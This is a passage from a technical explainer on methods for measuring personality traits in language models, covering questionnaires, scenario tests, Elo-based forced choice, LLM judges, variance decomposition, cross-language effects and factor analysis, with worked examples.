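Models that had only been pre-trained failed, while larger models trained to follow instructions did well. Their scores also correlated with the 11 other tests much as people's do, with higher agreeableness going with lower aggression, for example. But even in the best models, scores on supposedly different traits correlated at about 0.4, so the five axes overlapped considerably.

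These results may differ from those for the 56 models, whose answers mostly reflected bias, because the two studies measured different kinds of variation. Serapio-García and colleagues compared one model with itself under many biographies, while the later study compared different models in their default state. A questionnaire can be good at detecting which character a model is playing but poor at distinguishing one default assistant from another.

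The same distinction applies to their test of behaviour. They told the largest model in each of four families to play characters with a given trait set at one of nine levels, from extremely low to extremely high. Each character answered the questionnaire and wrote social media posts, which separate software scored for personality. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. Because the answers and the posts followed the same instruction about the trait, the correlation shows that a model can play an assigned character consistently across two tasks, but not that a default assistant's questionnaire scores predict its behaviour. In Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*, Gregory Serapio-García warns that a chatbot can report being very agreeable and still behave aggressively in real tasks.

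### Seven models beside seventy people

A study by Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff, published in November 2026, compared models in their default state with people. According to Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*, the researchers questioned seven models, ranging from GPT-3.5 and Orca 2 to Gemini 2.5, ten times each in German and put the same questions to 70 people. The models' self-descriptions were fairly stable across runs. The models described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did.

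Other questionnaire studies have found the same flattering profile, so the result could reflect socially desirable answering. But the researchers also collected written self-descriptions in which the models and people discussed their interests, their hopes and how they behave under stress. Ten people and six chatbots rated all 140 texts. The human raters scored the models' texts higher than the people's on every trait, with the largest gap in emotional stability.

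So the favourable impression also appears in free text, at least when the text is about the writer. The raters' beliefs about machines may partly explain this, because they could tell human from AI texts with 83% accuracy. Someone who recognises a chatbot's prose may rate it as emotionally stable because they don't expect a chatbot to panic.

### Choosing what to do in a scenario

In a scenario test, the model reads about a particular situation and chooses from several answers about what to do. Researchers decide in advance which answers indicate more of the trait, so the model does not have to describe itself. The best-known example for language models is TRAIT, by Lee and colleagues, which covers the Big Five and three "dark" traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

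TRAIT began as 71 items from human questionnaires. GPT-4 expanded them into 1,600 more specific descriptions, such as preferring sociable hobbies to solitary ones. For each description, GPT-4 selected five everyday situations from a large database of common-sense knowledge and wrote a question about each, for a total of 8,000 questions. Every question has four answers, two typical of someone high on the trait and two typical of someone low on it. Two psychologists tried to classify the answers to a sample of 200 questions as high or low, and they were right 97.5% of the time.

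*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives an example for extraversion in which the user asks how to approach someone called Giana and restart a conversation. One high-extraversion option is to stride over with a big smile and offer a high five, while a low-extraversion option is to join her quietly and let the conversation flow.

A model's score is essentially the percentage of questions on which it prefers a high option. Lee and colleagues presented the options in two orders and averaged the probabilities to reduce the influence of position. If a model gives a high option a probability of 0.60 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes later, the average is 0.50, so the apparent preference came entirely from position. The full test takes 16,000 prompts, but each needs only a one-letter reply.

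The scenarios almost eliminated refusals. Models declined only 3% of the Big Five questions when replying freely, and none in the multiple-choice format. Reordering the options changed 34% of the answers, down from 62% on the human questionnaire. Rewording changed 25% of the answers, which was no improvement on the questionnaire.

Answers also depended heavily on the situation. For each set of five scenarios from the same description, Lee and colleagues counted how often a model chose the high option. For extraversion, 53% of the sets split three to two in either direction. Fair coin tosses would produce such a split 62.5% of the time, so one answer does little to predict the next. Narcissism was much steadier, with all five answers the same in 61% of the sets. An average over hundreds of scenarios can still be precise, but it may do little to help a user predict what the model will do in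 a particular case.

Among nine models, the five trained as assistants averaged 78 out of 100 on agreeableness and 9 on the dark traits, compared with 67 and 27 for the four that had only been through pre-training. But the assistants scored lower on extraversion (33 against 47) and openness (56 against 68), although high scores on both are usually considered desirable. The scenario test therefore doesn't just reproduce the flattering profile from questionnaires. Lee and colleagues also followed one model, Llama 2 7B, through two stages of post-training. Training on example answers raised its agreeableness by 23 points and lowered its psychopathy by 50. Further training on preferences between answers changed no trait by more than 3 points.

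The extraversion scores may also be low because the model is giving advice in questions like the one about Giana. A quiet approach may simply be good advice to a stranger, just as a shy doctor and an outgoing one might both recommend rest. GPT-3.5 rated itself above the middle of the scale for extraversion on a questionnaire, but it was one of the five assistants that, on average, chose the extraverted option in only about a third of the scenarios. The questionnaire and the scenarios may well measure different things, even though both scores are called extraversion.

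Researchers still use TRAIT, but for different purposes. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) chose it over short human questionnaires because models' answers vary with chance, prompting and item order. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* uses it to measure how similar two models are by how often they give the same answer. Two models that answered at random would agree about 25% of the time. This measure of distance doesn't depend on the eight traits being the right axes, but it doesn't show in what ways the two models differ.

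### Forced choice between two traits

A different procedure tells the model to adopt one of two traits, such as "poetic" or "structured", for the conversation and not to reveal which it chose. The model then replies to a user's message, and an LLM judge decides which of the two traits the reply expresses. Because the model has to choose between them, it cannot present itself as having every desirable trait.

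Each comparison is like a match between two traits, and researchers can rank the traits with the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players. Every trait starts with the same rating, usually 1000. Before a match between traits A and B, the expected chance that A wins is

E(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) ÷ 400))

where R(A) and R(B) are their current ratings. Afterwards, A's new rating is

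R(A) + K × (S − E(A))

where S is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and K sets how far one match can move a rating. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

If two traits are both rated 1000 and K = 32, each is expected to win with probability 0.5, so the winner gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points and goes to 1016, while the loser drops to 984. A trait with a 200-point lead is expected to win with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−0.5)) = 0.76. It gains only about 8 points if it wins, because that result was likely, and drops by about 24 if it loses.

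Ratings calculated this way depend on the order of the matches. Suppose A and B both start at 1000, A wins the first match and B wins the second. After the first match, A has 1016 points and B has 984. Because B is now rated lower, its win earns 17.5 points instead of 16, so B finishes at 1001.5 and A at 998.5, although each won one match. To correct for this, researchers can shuffle the matches many times and average the ratings, or fit all the results at once.

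### Nine models and 144 traits

*Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026) applied this procedure to nine models from different developers, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Grok 4 Fast. The procedure and the list of 144 traits came from earlier work on training models' characters. Each model went through 10,256 comparisons, about one for each of the 10,296 possible pairs of traits, so each trait appeared in about 142 comparisons.

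The researchers used a version of GLM-4.5 Air without the usual post-training as the judge, hoping it would be less biased. They left the assistant versions of GLM out of the study because judges can favour text from models like themselves.

Spearman's rank correlation was used to compare the models' rankings. It is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average over all 36 pairs of models was 0.763. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were the most alike, at 0.906, and Qwen3 and Trinity-Mini were the least alike, at 0.636. "Structured" ranked first for six of the nine models and no lower than ninth for any. "Sycophantic" and "foolish" ranked in the bottom 15 for all nine.

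The models disagreed most about the traits in the middle of the ranking. Krishna and colleagues sorted the traits by their average rank and calculated how widely each trait's rank varied between models:

| Average position | Typical SD of rank | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 9.2 | structured, systematic, precise |
| 21–50 | 18.5 | technical, elaborate, confident |
| 51–100 | 22.5 | reflective, decisive, verbose |
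| Bottom group, to 144 | 15.7 | excitable, passionate, competitive |

The rank of "poetic" had an SD of 36.8 across models, and that of "playful" had an SD of 31.1. If the models had ranked the traits at random, the SD would have been about 42, so they hardly agreed on where to rank "poetic". Krishna and colleagues conclude that the middle traits give each model its distinct personality.

Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a trait can only have an average rank near the top if nearly every model ranks it there. Traits on which models disagree strongly end up nearer the middle. Middle traits can also have very similar ratings, so a few chance results can move them many places. Running the procedure twice on the same model would show how much of the variation is chance. Even so, traits such as "poetic" and "playful" are much better candidates for axes than "structured", which barely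 separates the models.

All nine models had higher ratings for traits that the researchers classed as assistant-like, such as "methodical" and "objective", than for creative ones such as "artistic" and "humorous". The models from xAI, Alibaba and Mistral came closest to neutral. GPT-5.1 was the least creative, with an average rating of 757 for the creative traits. By the Elo formula, a trait with that rating would win 20% of its matches against a trait rated 1000.

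The researchers also ran GPT-4o to see what had changed between two OpenAI models. The models' trait rankings correlated at 0.831, but "poetic" fell from 29th to 124th, while "patient" rose from 79th to 17th and "structured" from 9th to 1st. These shifts match complaints from users who found GPT-5 colder when it replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, which suggests that an overall correlation can hide changes users care about.

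The study's use of a single judge is a weakness. Headings and numbered lists make "structured" easy to recognise, while "patient" may be hard to detect in one reply. If the judge picks the more visible trait whenever it is unsure, that trait will win more often for every model. The models' scores would then look similar partly because the same judge assessed them all. Repeating a sample of the comparisons with other judges, and with people, would reveal this bias.

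Elo ratings also compare traits only within one model. The total number of points is fixed, so a trait can rise only if others fall. If one model is mildly structured and mildly poetic, and another is strongly both, the two can have identical ratings. The instruction to adopt a trait is also artificial, because it shows which of two traits a model picks when it has to choose, and the model's ordinary replies might show neither.

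### Rating open answers with a judge

An LLM judge can also rate ordinary replies that the model wrote without any mention of traits. This comes closest to what users see, and it works for any trait someone can describe. The difficulty is getting the judge to apply the description as its author intended.

A scale for rating "caution" from 1 to 5 works better if it describes the behaviour at each point, because otherwise the judge has to decide what a 3 means. For an agent that edits files, 1 could mean that it deletes files without checking them, 3 that it checks their contents first, and 5 that it also asks the user for permission. The instructions should also list what to ignore, such as length and politeness, or the judge may give a long, courteous reply high scores for several unrelated traits.

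Another solution is to replace the scale with many yes-or-no questions. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, measure how models treat people using 809 criteria, each describing one observable behaviour and labelled desirable or undesirable. Their judge assessed 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, an average of six for each model and criterion. The models differed by 15.9 percentage points in how often they showed desirable behaviour but by 38.6 points in how often they avoided undesirable behaviour, two rates that a single score for "helpful character" would have combined.

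Archiwaranguprok and colleagues checked the judge against experts, whose majority verdict matched it in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If chance would produce agreement half the time, kappa is (0.833 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.67, which matches the reported value. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

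An error rate of one in six makes models look more alike than they are. Suppose that the experts are right, that the judge's error rate is the same whether or not a behaviour is present, and that two models show the behaviour in 80% and 60% of conversations. The judge will find it in 0.80 × 0.833 + 0.20 × 0.167 = 70% of the first model's conversations and 57% of the second's. The measured gap is therefore 13 points instead of 20. Scoring more conversations would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the bias.

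### Checking a judge against people

Language model judges can agree closely with people about personality. *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities* (Cao and Kosinski, 2024) compared ChatGPT-4's ratings of 226 public figures with the averaged ratings given by 600 people, and found correlations between 0.76 and 0.87. But the model had probably read a lot about those figures during training, including other people's opinions of them, so judging an unknown writer from one text is harder.

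A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the ratings are at the right level. If a judge rates everyone one point higher than people do, the correlation is perfect but every rating is one point too high. In the Mainz study, chatbot raters gave the human writers higher scores for openness and self-esteem than human raters did. Such an offset is harmless when the same judge ranks several models, but not when someone compares a judge's scores for models with people's scores for people.

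A calibration study needs at least two figures for each trait, the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings and the average difference between them. Several people should rate the same sample of replies without knowing which model wrote them. If they disagree with one another, the scale probably needs rewriting before their ratings are used to assess the judge. Researchers should also calculate the average difference separately for each model, because a judge that is accurate overall may still score one model too high.

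A judge's bias is most likely to raise the scores of models from its own family. Krishna and colleagues dealt with this by excluding such models, which left those models without scores. Another option is to use judges from several families and leave out each judge's ratings of models from its own family, but this can create a new bias. Suppose there are three judges, X, Y and Z, and Z rates everything 0.6 points higher than the other two. Models from X's family receive the average of Y and Z, which is 0.3 points too high, while models from Z's family receive the average of X and Y, which is not inflated. To prevent this, researchers can have all the judges rate a common set of replies from unrelated models, and subtract each judge's average on that set from its other ratings.

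### The four procedures compared

| Procedure | What the model does | Scoring rule | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating-scale questionnaire | Rates statements about itself | Reverse the reverse-keyed answers, then average | Lowest: 44 to 300 short answers per run | Preference for one end of the scale; flattering answers |
| Scenario multiple choice | Picks one of four responses to a situation | Percentage of high-trait options, averaged over option orders | Low per question, but TRAIT has 8,000 questions | Position effects; advice may differ from the model's own conduct |
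| Forced choice between traits | Acts out one of two named traits | Elo ratings from the judge's verdicts | High: about 10,000 replies and as many verdicts for 144 traits | Easily visible traits win too often; ratings show only relative strength |
| Open answers with an LLM judge | Replies to ordinary requests | Average rating, or percentage of criteria met | High: full replies, verdicts and human ratings for calibration | Vague scales; judges that are too generous or favour their own family |

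## Separating the model from its prompt, task and language

Every trait score comes from a model doing a specific task, such as answering one set of questions in English or editing files. Suppose an agent scores 70 for caution while it edits files. Part of that score may come from the model, and part from the task, because file editing makes most agents careful. Another part may come from how this model treats files in particular, which could be quite different from how it treats calendars. The rest is chance. A coordinate in a trait space should include only the part that comes from the model itself, because only that part carries over to other tasks.

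### Splitting the variance

One way to separate these parts is to write each score as a sum:

y(m, t, i) = overall mean + model(m) + task(t) + model-by-task(m, t) + leftover(m, t, i)

Here y(m, t, i) is the score of the i-th answer that model m gives on task t.

- model(m) is how far the model is above or below the other models, averaged over all the tasks.
- task(t) is how far the task raises or lowers every model's score.
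- model-by-task(m, t) is whatever is specific to this model on this task. It is positive for an agent's caution with files if the agent takes more care there than its own average and the task would lead one to expect.
- leftover(m, t, i) is the difference between one answer and the next by the same model on the same task.

The task's effect cancels out if every model does the same tasks. If they do different tasks, its effect can be mistaken for a difference between models. For example, an agent tested only on file editing will look more cautious than one tested on small talk. Zhao and colleagues used runs that others had published, so they had to estimate and subtract the effects of the task and of the software around the model before they could compare models.

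The variance of each remaining part shows how much it matters. Suppose several models do the same ten tasks and give two answers on each. Researchers can then find the variances in three steps, with the usual corrections for small samples:

1. Two answers by the same model on the same task differ only in the leftover part. If their variance is 36, the leftover variance is 36.
2. Average each pair of answers, then remove the model's overall average and the task's. Suppose the remainder has a variance of 26. Each pair's average still contains half the leftover variance, which is 18, so the model-by-task variance is 26 − 18 = 8.
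3. Average all 20 answers for each model. Suppose these averages have a variance of 6.6. The model-by-task part contributes 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8 and the leftover part 36 ÷ 20 = 1.8. The other 4 is the variance of the models themselves.

The reliability of the averages is the share of their variance that comes from the models:

reliability = model variance ÷ (model variance + model-by-task variance ÷ tasks + leftover variance ÷ total answers)

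Here it is 4 ÷ 6.6 = 0.61. If each model had given its 20 answers on a single task, the result would have been 4 ÷ (4 + 8 + 1.8) = 0.29. The table gives some other designs with the same three variances.

| Tasks | Answers per task | Total answers | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.87 |

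Varying the tasks raises reliability much more than repeating one task. Ten times as many answers on one task raise the reliability only from 0.29 to 0.33, and no number of answers on that task could raise it above 4 ÷ 12 = 0.33, because repetition reduces only the leftover part. Spreading the original 20 answers over ten tasks doubles the reliability.

Among the designs with 20 answers, one answer on each of 20 tasks does best, but it can't separate model-by-task variation from leftover variation, because that requires a second answer on the same task. A pilot study therefore needs at least two answers per task, and the main study can then use one.

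The tasks also have to resemble the ones the score is supposed to cover. Ten coding tasks may give a reliable score for caution in coding, but they don't measure caution in conversation. Researchers can also add wordings, languages or system prompts to the formula as further sources of variance. Psychologists call this approach generalizability theory.

### Three reliability statistics

Public data rarely include results for every model on every task, so Zhao and colleagues calculate three statistics for each behaviour. Each statistic rules out a different reason the behaviour might look like a trait when it isn't one.

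**Split-half reliability** rules out averages that depend on a few odd runs. Researchers divide each model's runs on a task into two random halves, average the behaviour in each half, and correlate the two sets of averages. Half the runs give a less reliable average than all of them, so the Spearman–Brown formula adjusts the correlation r upwards:

split-half reliability = 2r ÷ (1 + r)

A correlation of 0.54 between the halves becomes 0.70, the conventional minimum. Because a single split can give a high correlation by chance, Zhao and colleagues average the result over ten random splits.

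**Cross-task correlation** rules out behaviours that distinguish models on some tasks only. For each pair of tasks a and b, researchers correlate the models' averages on the two tasks, and then they average over all the pairs:

cross-task correlation = mean over pairs (a, b) of corr[average(m, a), average(m, b)]

Each correlation runs over the models that did both tasks.

The two statistics can differ widely on the same data. With the variances from the example and 20 answers on each task, the split-half reliability within a task is (4 + 8) ÷ (4 + 8 + 1.8) = 0.87, but the expected correlation between tasks is only 4 ÷ 13.8 = 0.29. Both halves of the runs come from the same task, so the split-half method counts the model-by-task variance as model variance. A study that reports only a high split-half reliability may have precisely measured behaviour that is specific to one task.

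**The intraclass correlation** (ICC) rules out behaviours on which models barely differ:

ICC(1) = variance between models ÷ (variance between models + variance within models)

The variance within models is the variance among runs of the same model. Even when it is large, the other two statistics can be high if there are many runs. Suppose that the variance between models is 0.5, the leftover variance is 36 and there is no model-by-task part. With 500 runs per task, the split-half reliability and the cross-task correlation are both 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 36 ÷ 500) = 0.87, but the ICC is only 0.5 ÷ 36.5 = 0.014. The differences between these models are real but would be hard to notice in a single run. Zierahn and colleagues reported the same kind of figure as the ICC when they attributed 3% of the variance on a Big Five questionnaire to differences between 244 models.

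### Changing the order and wording of the questions

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, by Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, describes PERSIST, a framework for the largest test of how much circumstances affect questionnaire answers. The test covered 25 open models with between 1 billion and 685 billion parameters (weights). The methods section lists 29 models, including two of Anthropic's closed Claude models, which were used only in the reasoning experiment. The models gave over two million answers to a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and a 27-item test of the three dark traits.

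Tosato and colleagues put the questions in 250 random orders and, separately, wrote 100 paraphrases of each question. In most of their experiments, a model answered the questions one by one with its earlier answers still in the conversation. They set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick its most probable answer, so differences between runs came from the order or wording of the questions rather than random sampling. They mainly report the standard deviation of a model's answers to the same question across runs.

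**Model size.** Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. They also gave more extreme answers, rating themselves higher on desirable traits and lower on undesirable ones. Tosato and colleagues note that this alone could reduce the variation, since a model that already answers 5 cannot go higher.

**Persona.** The researchers compared the default assistant with a teacher, a Buddhist monk, and personas with antisocial personality disorder and schizophrenia. Answers varied less for the monk than for the assistant, and more for the persona with schizophrenia. The paper suggests that inconsistency might serve as a sign of misalignment. But disorganised thinking is a symptom of schizophrenia, so erratic answers from a model playing this persona may reflect accurate role-play rather than misalignment.

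**Reasoning.** Answers varied more when models reasoned in writing before answering, and for OpenAI's GPT-OSS models they varied more as reasoning effort increased. This experiment used a temperature of 0.6 because reasoning models work poorly at zero. At that temperature, each run could produce a different chain of reasoning and reach a different conclusion.

The models were usually more certain of each answer after reasoning, even though their answers agreed less from run to run. Tosato and colleagues measured certainty by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the probability the model gives its answer, so an answer with a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2. Once a model has written "so I would agree", it is almost certain to answer "4", but in another run it might argue the other way. The probability of an answer in one run is therefore a poor substitute for repeating the test to see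 whether the answer changes.

**Conversation history.** Keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation greatly increased the variation in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters but reduced it in the four larger models. Earlier answers may help larger models stay consistent and interfere with the answers of smaller ones, but four models are too few to be sure at what size the effect reverses.

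Tosato and colleagues rewrote the questions to suit language models, for instance replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", and found about as much variation as before. So the instability does not come only from asking a program about human experiences.

They conclude that current models may lack "the architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour. That goes well beyond the evidence, because the experiments measured only answers to questionnaires. An SD of 0.3 is also a small variation, since a model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth has this SD.

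Trait scores average several answers, which reduces the error further if the answers vary independently. With nine questions per trait, an SD of 0.3 for each answer becomes 0.3 ÷ √9 = 0.1 for the score. But if a new order moves all nine answers in the same direction, the SD remains 0.3. Both figures are larger than the 0.03-point range in agreeableness among the three OpenAI models, but smaller than the 0.57-point gap in conscientiousness between GPT-4o and GPT-5. How stable a score needs to be depends on the size of the difference being measured.

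In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on people as well as models. The models' scores varied more than people's when both retook the same test, and the models were inconsistent when the questions were reworded. Wang and colleagues therefore propose that a model's personality is "distributed", meaning that its traits depend on the input instead of being fixed.

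The date of a test can matter too. *Personality testing of large language models*, a 2024 study, found that models' questionnaire scores had limited stability over time. A developer can also replace a model without changing the name users see, so each score should be reported with the exact model version and the test date.

### The same questions in another language

If circumstances moved every model's score by the same amount, researchers could subtract the effect. A study in *Royal Society Open Science* found differences between languages that are harder to remove. According to PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak* (2026), researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China gave a 60-item Big Five questionnaire to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat. Each model took it 30 times in English and 30 times in Chinese, and Le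 Chat, which is made in France, also took it in French. Two of the models had these average scores for openness on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Model | English | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 4.74 | 4.03 | 4.385 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.38 | 4.81 | 4.595 |

ChatGPT-4o is the more open of the two models in English and the less open in Chinese. The model and language averages capture little of the variation in these four scores. The overall mean is 4.49. Each model's average differs from it by 0.105, and each language's average (4.56 for English and 4.42 for Chinese) differs by 0.07. If only these two effects mattered, ChatGPT-4o's English score would be 4.49 − 0.105 + 0.07 = 4.455, but it is 4.74, which is 0.285 higher. The other three scores also differ from their expected values by 0.285, up or down.

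Squaring the effects shows how much of the variance in the four scores each one explains. The interaction between model and language accounts for 84%, the models for 11% and the languages for 5%. These shares describe one trait and two models whose scores move in opposite directions, so they probably overstate the typical interaction. The researchers also found differences between languages on other traits, including agreeableness and conscientiousness.

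More runs would not have changed this result. If a model's openness score had a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs, the standard error of an average over 30 runs would be 0.3 ÷ √30, or about 0.05, which is much smaller than the shifts of 0.71 for ChatGPT-4o and 0.43 for DeepSeek-V3. The 30 runs make each score precise for its own language, just as 20 answers on one task give a precise score for that task.

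Inaccurate translation is also an unconvincing explanation, because stronger wording in Chinese would tend to lower every model's score, whereas one of these scores fell and the other rose. Translation could only produce this result if the two models interpreted the Chinese statements differently. The models' training texts and post-training may well have differed between the two languages, but the scores alone are not enough to identify the cause. The models' answers also did not closely match the response patterns of people in their developers' countries. The researchers advise against using chatbots as stand-ins for people in surveys.

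People's personality scores can change with language too. The British Psychological Society describes a 2006 study by Nairán Ramírez-Esparza and colleagues, who found such changes in bilingual people and ruled out translation as the cause. They attributed the changes to cultural frame switching, the tendency of people who have absorbed two cultures to interpret the world through whichever one their surroundings bring to mind. A change in a model's scores between languages is therefore not by itself evidence that the model lacks stable traits.

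Language also affects the advice that models give. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, researchers described a person with possible symptoms of depression to ChatGPT-4o and asked how likely it was to recommend seeing a therapist. Its average rating was 81.2 in English and 72.3 in Chinese. Whether the person was a native English speaker in the United States or a native Chinese speaker in China made no significant difference. Language accounted for about 35% of the variance in the ratings, after allowing for the other effects.

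Several models may share some of this effect. ChatGPT-4o rated the person's depression slightly higher in English (68.2 against 66.7), and so did DeepSeek-V3. Shared shifts cancel out when researchers compare models within one language, but they affect comparisons between one model's English score and another's Chinese score.

A model's style and reasoning can also vary with the language it is used in. *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which models gave more relationship-focused and context-aware responses in Chinese, and more individualistic and analytical ones in English. *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* (Tran, 2026) reports on a study that found more "polite phrasing" and "greater warmth" in Claude's Arabic. Comparing models' warmth using only English prompts could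 therefore mislead people who use them in Arabic.

### Inconsistent people

Psychologists have argued about the same problem since the 1960s. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel pointed out that people's behaviour in one situation correlates only weakly with their behaviour in another, rarely above 0.30. Scores on personality tests predicted behaviour in particular situations no better. Mischel concluded that behaviour depends mainly on the situation, and that psychologists had exaggerated the importance of broad traits. Zhao and colleagues use his figure of 0.30 as their minimum for the cross-task correlation, which requires models to be about as consistent as people.

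Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that single acts are unreliable measurements, and that psychologists should average over many occasions. The general form of the Spearman–Brown formula shows how much this helps. If single occasions correlate at r, then averages over n occasions correlate at

nr ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.30 and n = 10, the result is 3 ÷ 3.7 = 0.81. So averages can correlate strongly even when single acts correlate weakly, and a person's general level of talkativeness can be quite stable. Averaging over occasions is laborious with people but much easier with language models, which can do hundreds of tasks in an afternoon.

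But a reliable average does not make the next act predictable. If single occasions correlate at 0.30, a ten-occasion average correlates with one new occasion at only about √(0.81 × 0.30) = 0.49. Knowing the person's average perfectly would raise this only to √0.30 = 0.55. Epstein's claim about averages and Mischel's claim about single acts are therefore both right. Epstein limited his own claim in his paper's subtitle, "On predicting most of the people much of the time".

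Mischel later worked with Yuichi Shoda on a theory in which personality includes the pattern of a person's reactions to different situations. Wang and colleagues describe personality in this theory as a dynamic system in which particular situations trigger particular behaviour. Suppose one child hits back when other children tease him but obeys when an adult warns him, while a second child tolerates teasing but hits out when an adult warns him. The two might be equally aggressive on average. But if each child reacts the same way week after week, his pattern of reactions is part of his character. Psychologists call this a stable if–then pattern.

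If–then patterns and inconsistency look the same in an average. To distinguish them, researchers can measure each model twice in each situation with fresh prompts, subtract the averages for the model and the situation, and correlate what remains. A high correlation means that the model departs from its average in the same situations each time. With the variances from the example and 20 answers per task, the expected correlation is 8 ÷ (8 + 36 ÷ 20) = 0.82, so the pattern would appear very stable. With two answers per task, it is 8 ÷ (8 + 36 ÷ 2) = 0.31, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that there was no pattern.

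This matters for the "distributed" personality that Wang and colleagues propose. The scores of the models they tested depend on the input, but that could happen whether a model has consistent if–then patterns or answers haphazardly. ChatGPT-4o's lower openness in Chinese looks more like a consistent pattern, since it is a difference between averages of 30 runs.

### One position or several

When the model-by-task part is large, a single point can accurately give a model's general level but poorly predict its behaviour on a given task. In the worked example, the models' general levels have an SD of √4 = 2, while their departures from those levels on individual tasks have an SD of √8 ≈ 2.8. Two models with neighbouring points in the trait space may therefore behave quite differently on most tasks. The coordinate equation has no term for the situation, so all these departures count as error.

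A more accurate description gives the model a separate position for each context, such as one for English and one for Chinese. This takes more data, because each position rests on fewer answers. Suppose each model has done ten tasks and someone wants to predict one model's average behaviour on one of them. They can use the model's average for that task alone, or its overall average adjusted for the task's difficulty. With the variances from the example, the expected squared errors are as follows.

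| Answers per task | Error using the task's own average | Error using the overall average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 ÷ 2 = 18.0 | 7.2 + 36 ÷ 20 = 9.0 |
| 5 | 36 ÷ 5 = 7.2 | 7.2 + 36 ÷ 50 = 7.9 |
| 20 | 36 ÷ 20 = 1.8 | 7.2 + 36 ÷ 200 = 7.4 |

The 7.2 is the model-by-task variance that the overall average cannot capture. It equals 8 × (1 − 1 ÷ 10) because the task is itself one of the ten in the average. With two answers per task, the single position predicts better, even though the models behave differently on different tasks. From five answers onwards, separate positions predict better, and with 20, far better. A weighted combination of the two averages would predict at least as well as either, with more weight on the task's own average as the number of answers grows.

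Giving a model a separate position for each context is most useful when there are few contexts and someone can identify them in advance. Language meets both conditions, so a company that wants a chatbot for customers in China can compare models' positions in Chinese and ignore those in English. Separate positions for coding, research and conversation are also practical, but a separate position for every possible prompt would not summarise the model's behaviour. The context may also change during use, as when a model drifts away from its default persona in a long conversation.

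For a task that nobody has measured, only the general position is available. If the new task is similar in kind to the measured ones, even a perfectly measured general position accounts for only 4 ÷ (4 + 8), or a third, of the variance in the models' average behaviour on it. Researchers who publish a single position should also publish the model-by-task variance, so that readers can work out how far to rely on that position for their own tasks.

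## Deriving the axes from recorded behaviour

The methods described so far all require someone to name the traits first. Researchers can instead record many small behaviours, such as how often an agent states a plan or writes "we", and find which ones rise and fall together across models. Factor analysis, the method behind the Big Five, turns these groups of behaviours into axes. The researcher still decides which behaviours to record.

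### The procedure

Zhao and colleagues follow the standard steps:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each behaviour. Each cell holds the model's average over its runs, after removing the effects of task and software.
2. Standardise each column, so that every behaviour has equal weight.
3. Calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. With 48 behaviours, there are 48 × 47 ÷ 2 = 1,128 correlations.
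4. Check that the correlations are worth summarising. Bartlett's test shows whether they could all be chance. The Kaiser–Meyer–Olkin measure (KMO) compares each correlation with what remains of it after allowing for the other behaviours. It approaches 1 when whole groups of behaviours vary together, and is only 0.5 when behaviours are related in isolated pairs.
5. Choose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which compares the table with random numbers.
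6. Estimate the loadings that best reproduce the correlations.
7. Rotate the axes to make the loadings easier to interpret.
8. Calculate each model's score on each factor as a weighted sum of its standardised behaviours.

Parallel analysis compares the eigenvalues of the real data with those of random data. A factor's eigenvalue is the amount of variance along its axis, in units where a single standardised behaviour has a variance of 1. Researchers generate hundreds of random tables of the same size as the real one (Zhao and colleagues used 500) and calculate the eigenvalues of each. They keep the first factor if its eigenvalue is larger than the first eigenvalue in 95% of the random tables. They then compare the second factor with the second eigenvalues, and so on until a factor fails.

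This comparison is necessary because chance alone can produce a large factor when there are few models. With 80 models and 48 unrelated behaviours, the largest eigenvalue would typically be about 3. An older rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, so it would keep many factors that are only noise. *GENSTRAT* (2026) measured the skill of twelve models at 50 games, and the first factor explained 38% of the variance, only slightly more than the 33% threshold for random data.

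### Four behaviours and two factors

Suppose two factors, planful and friendly, underlie four recorded behaviours. The right-hand columns of the table give the loadings after a 45-degree rotation of both axes.

| Behaviour | Planful | Friendly | Rotated axis P | Rotated axis Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a plan | 0.8 | 0 | 0.566 | 0.566 |
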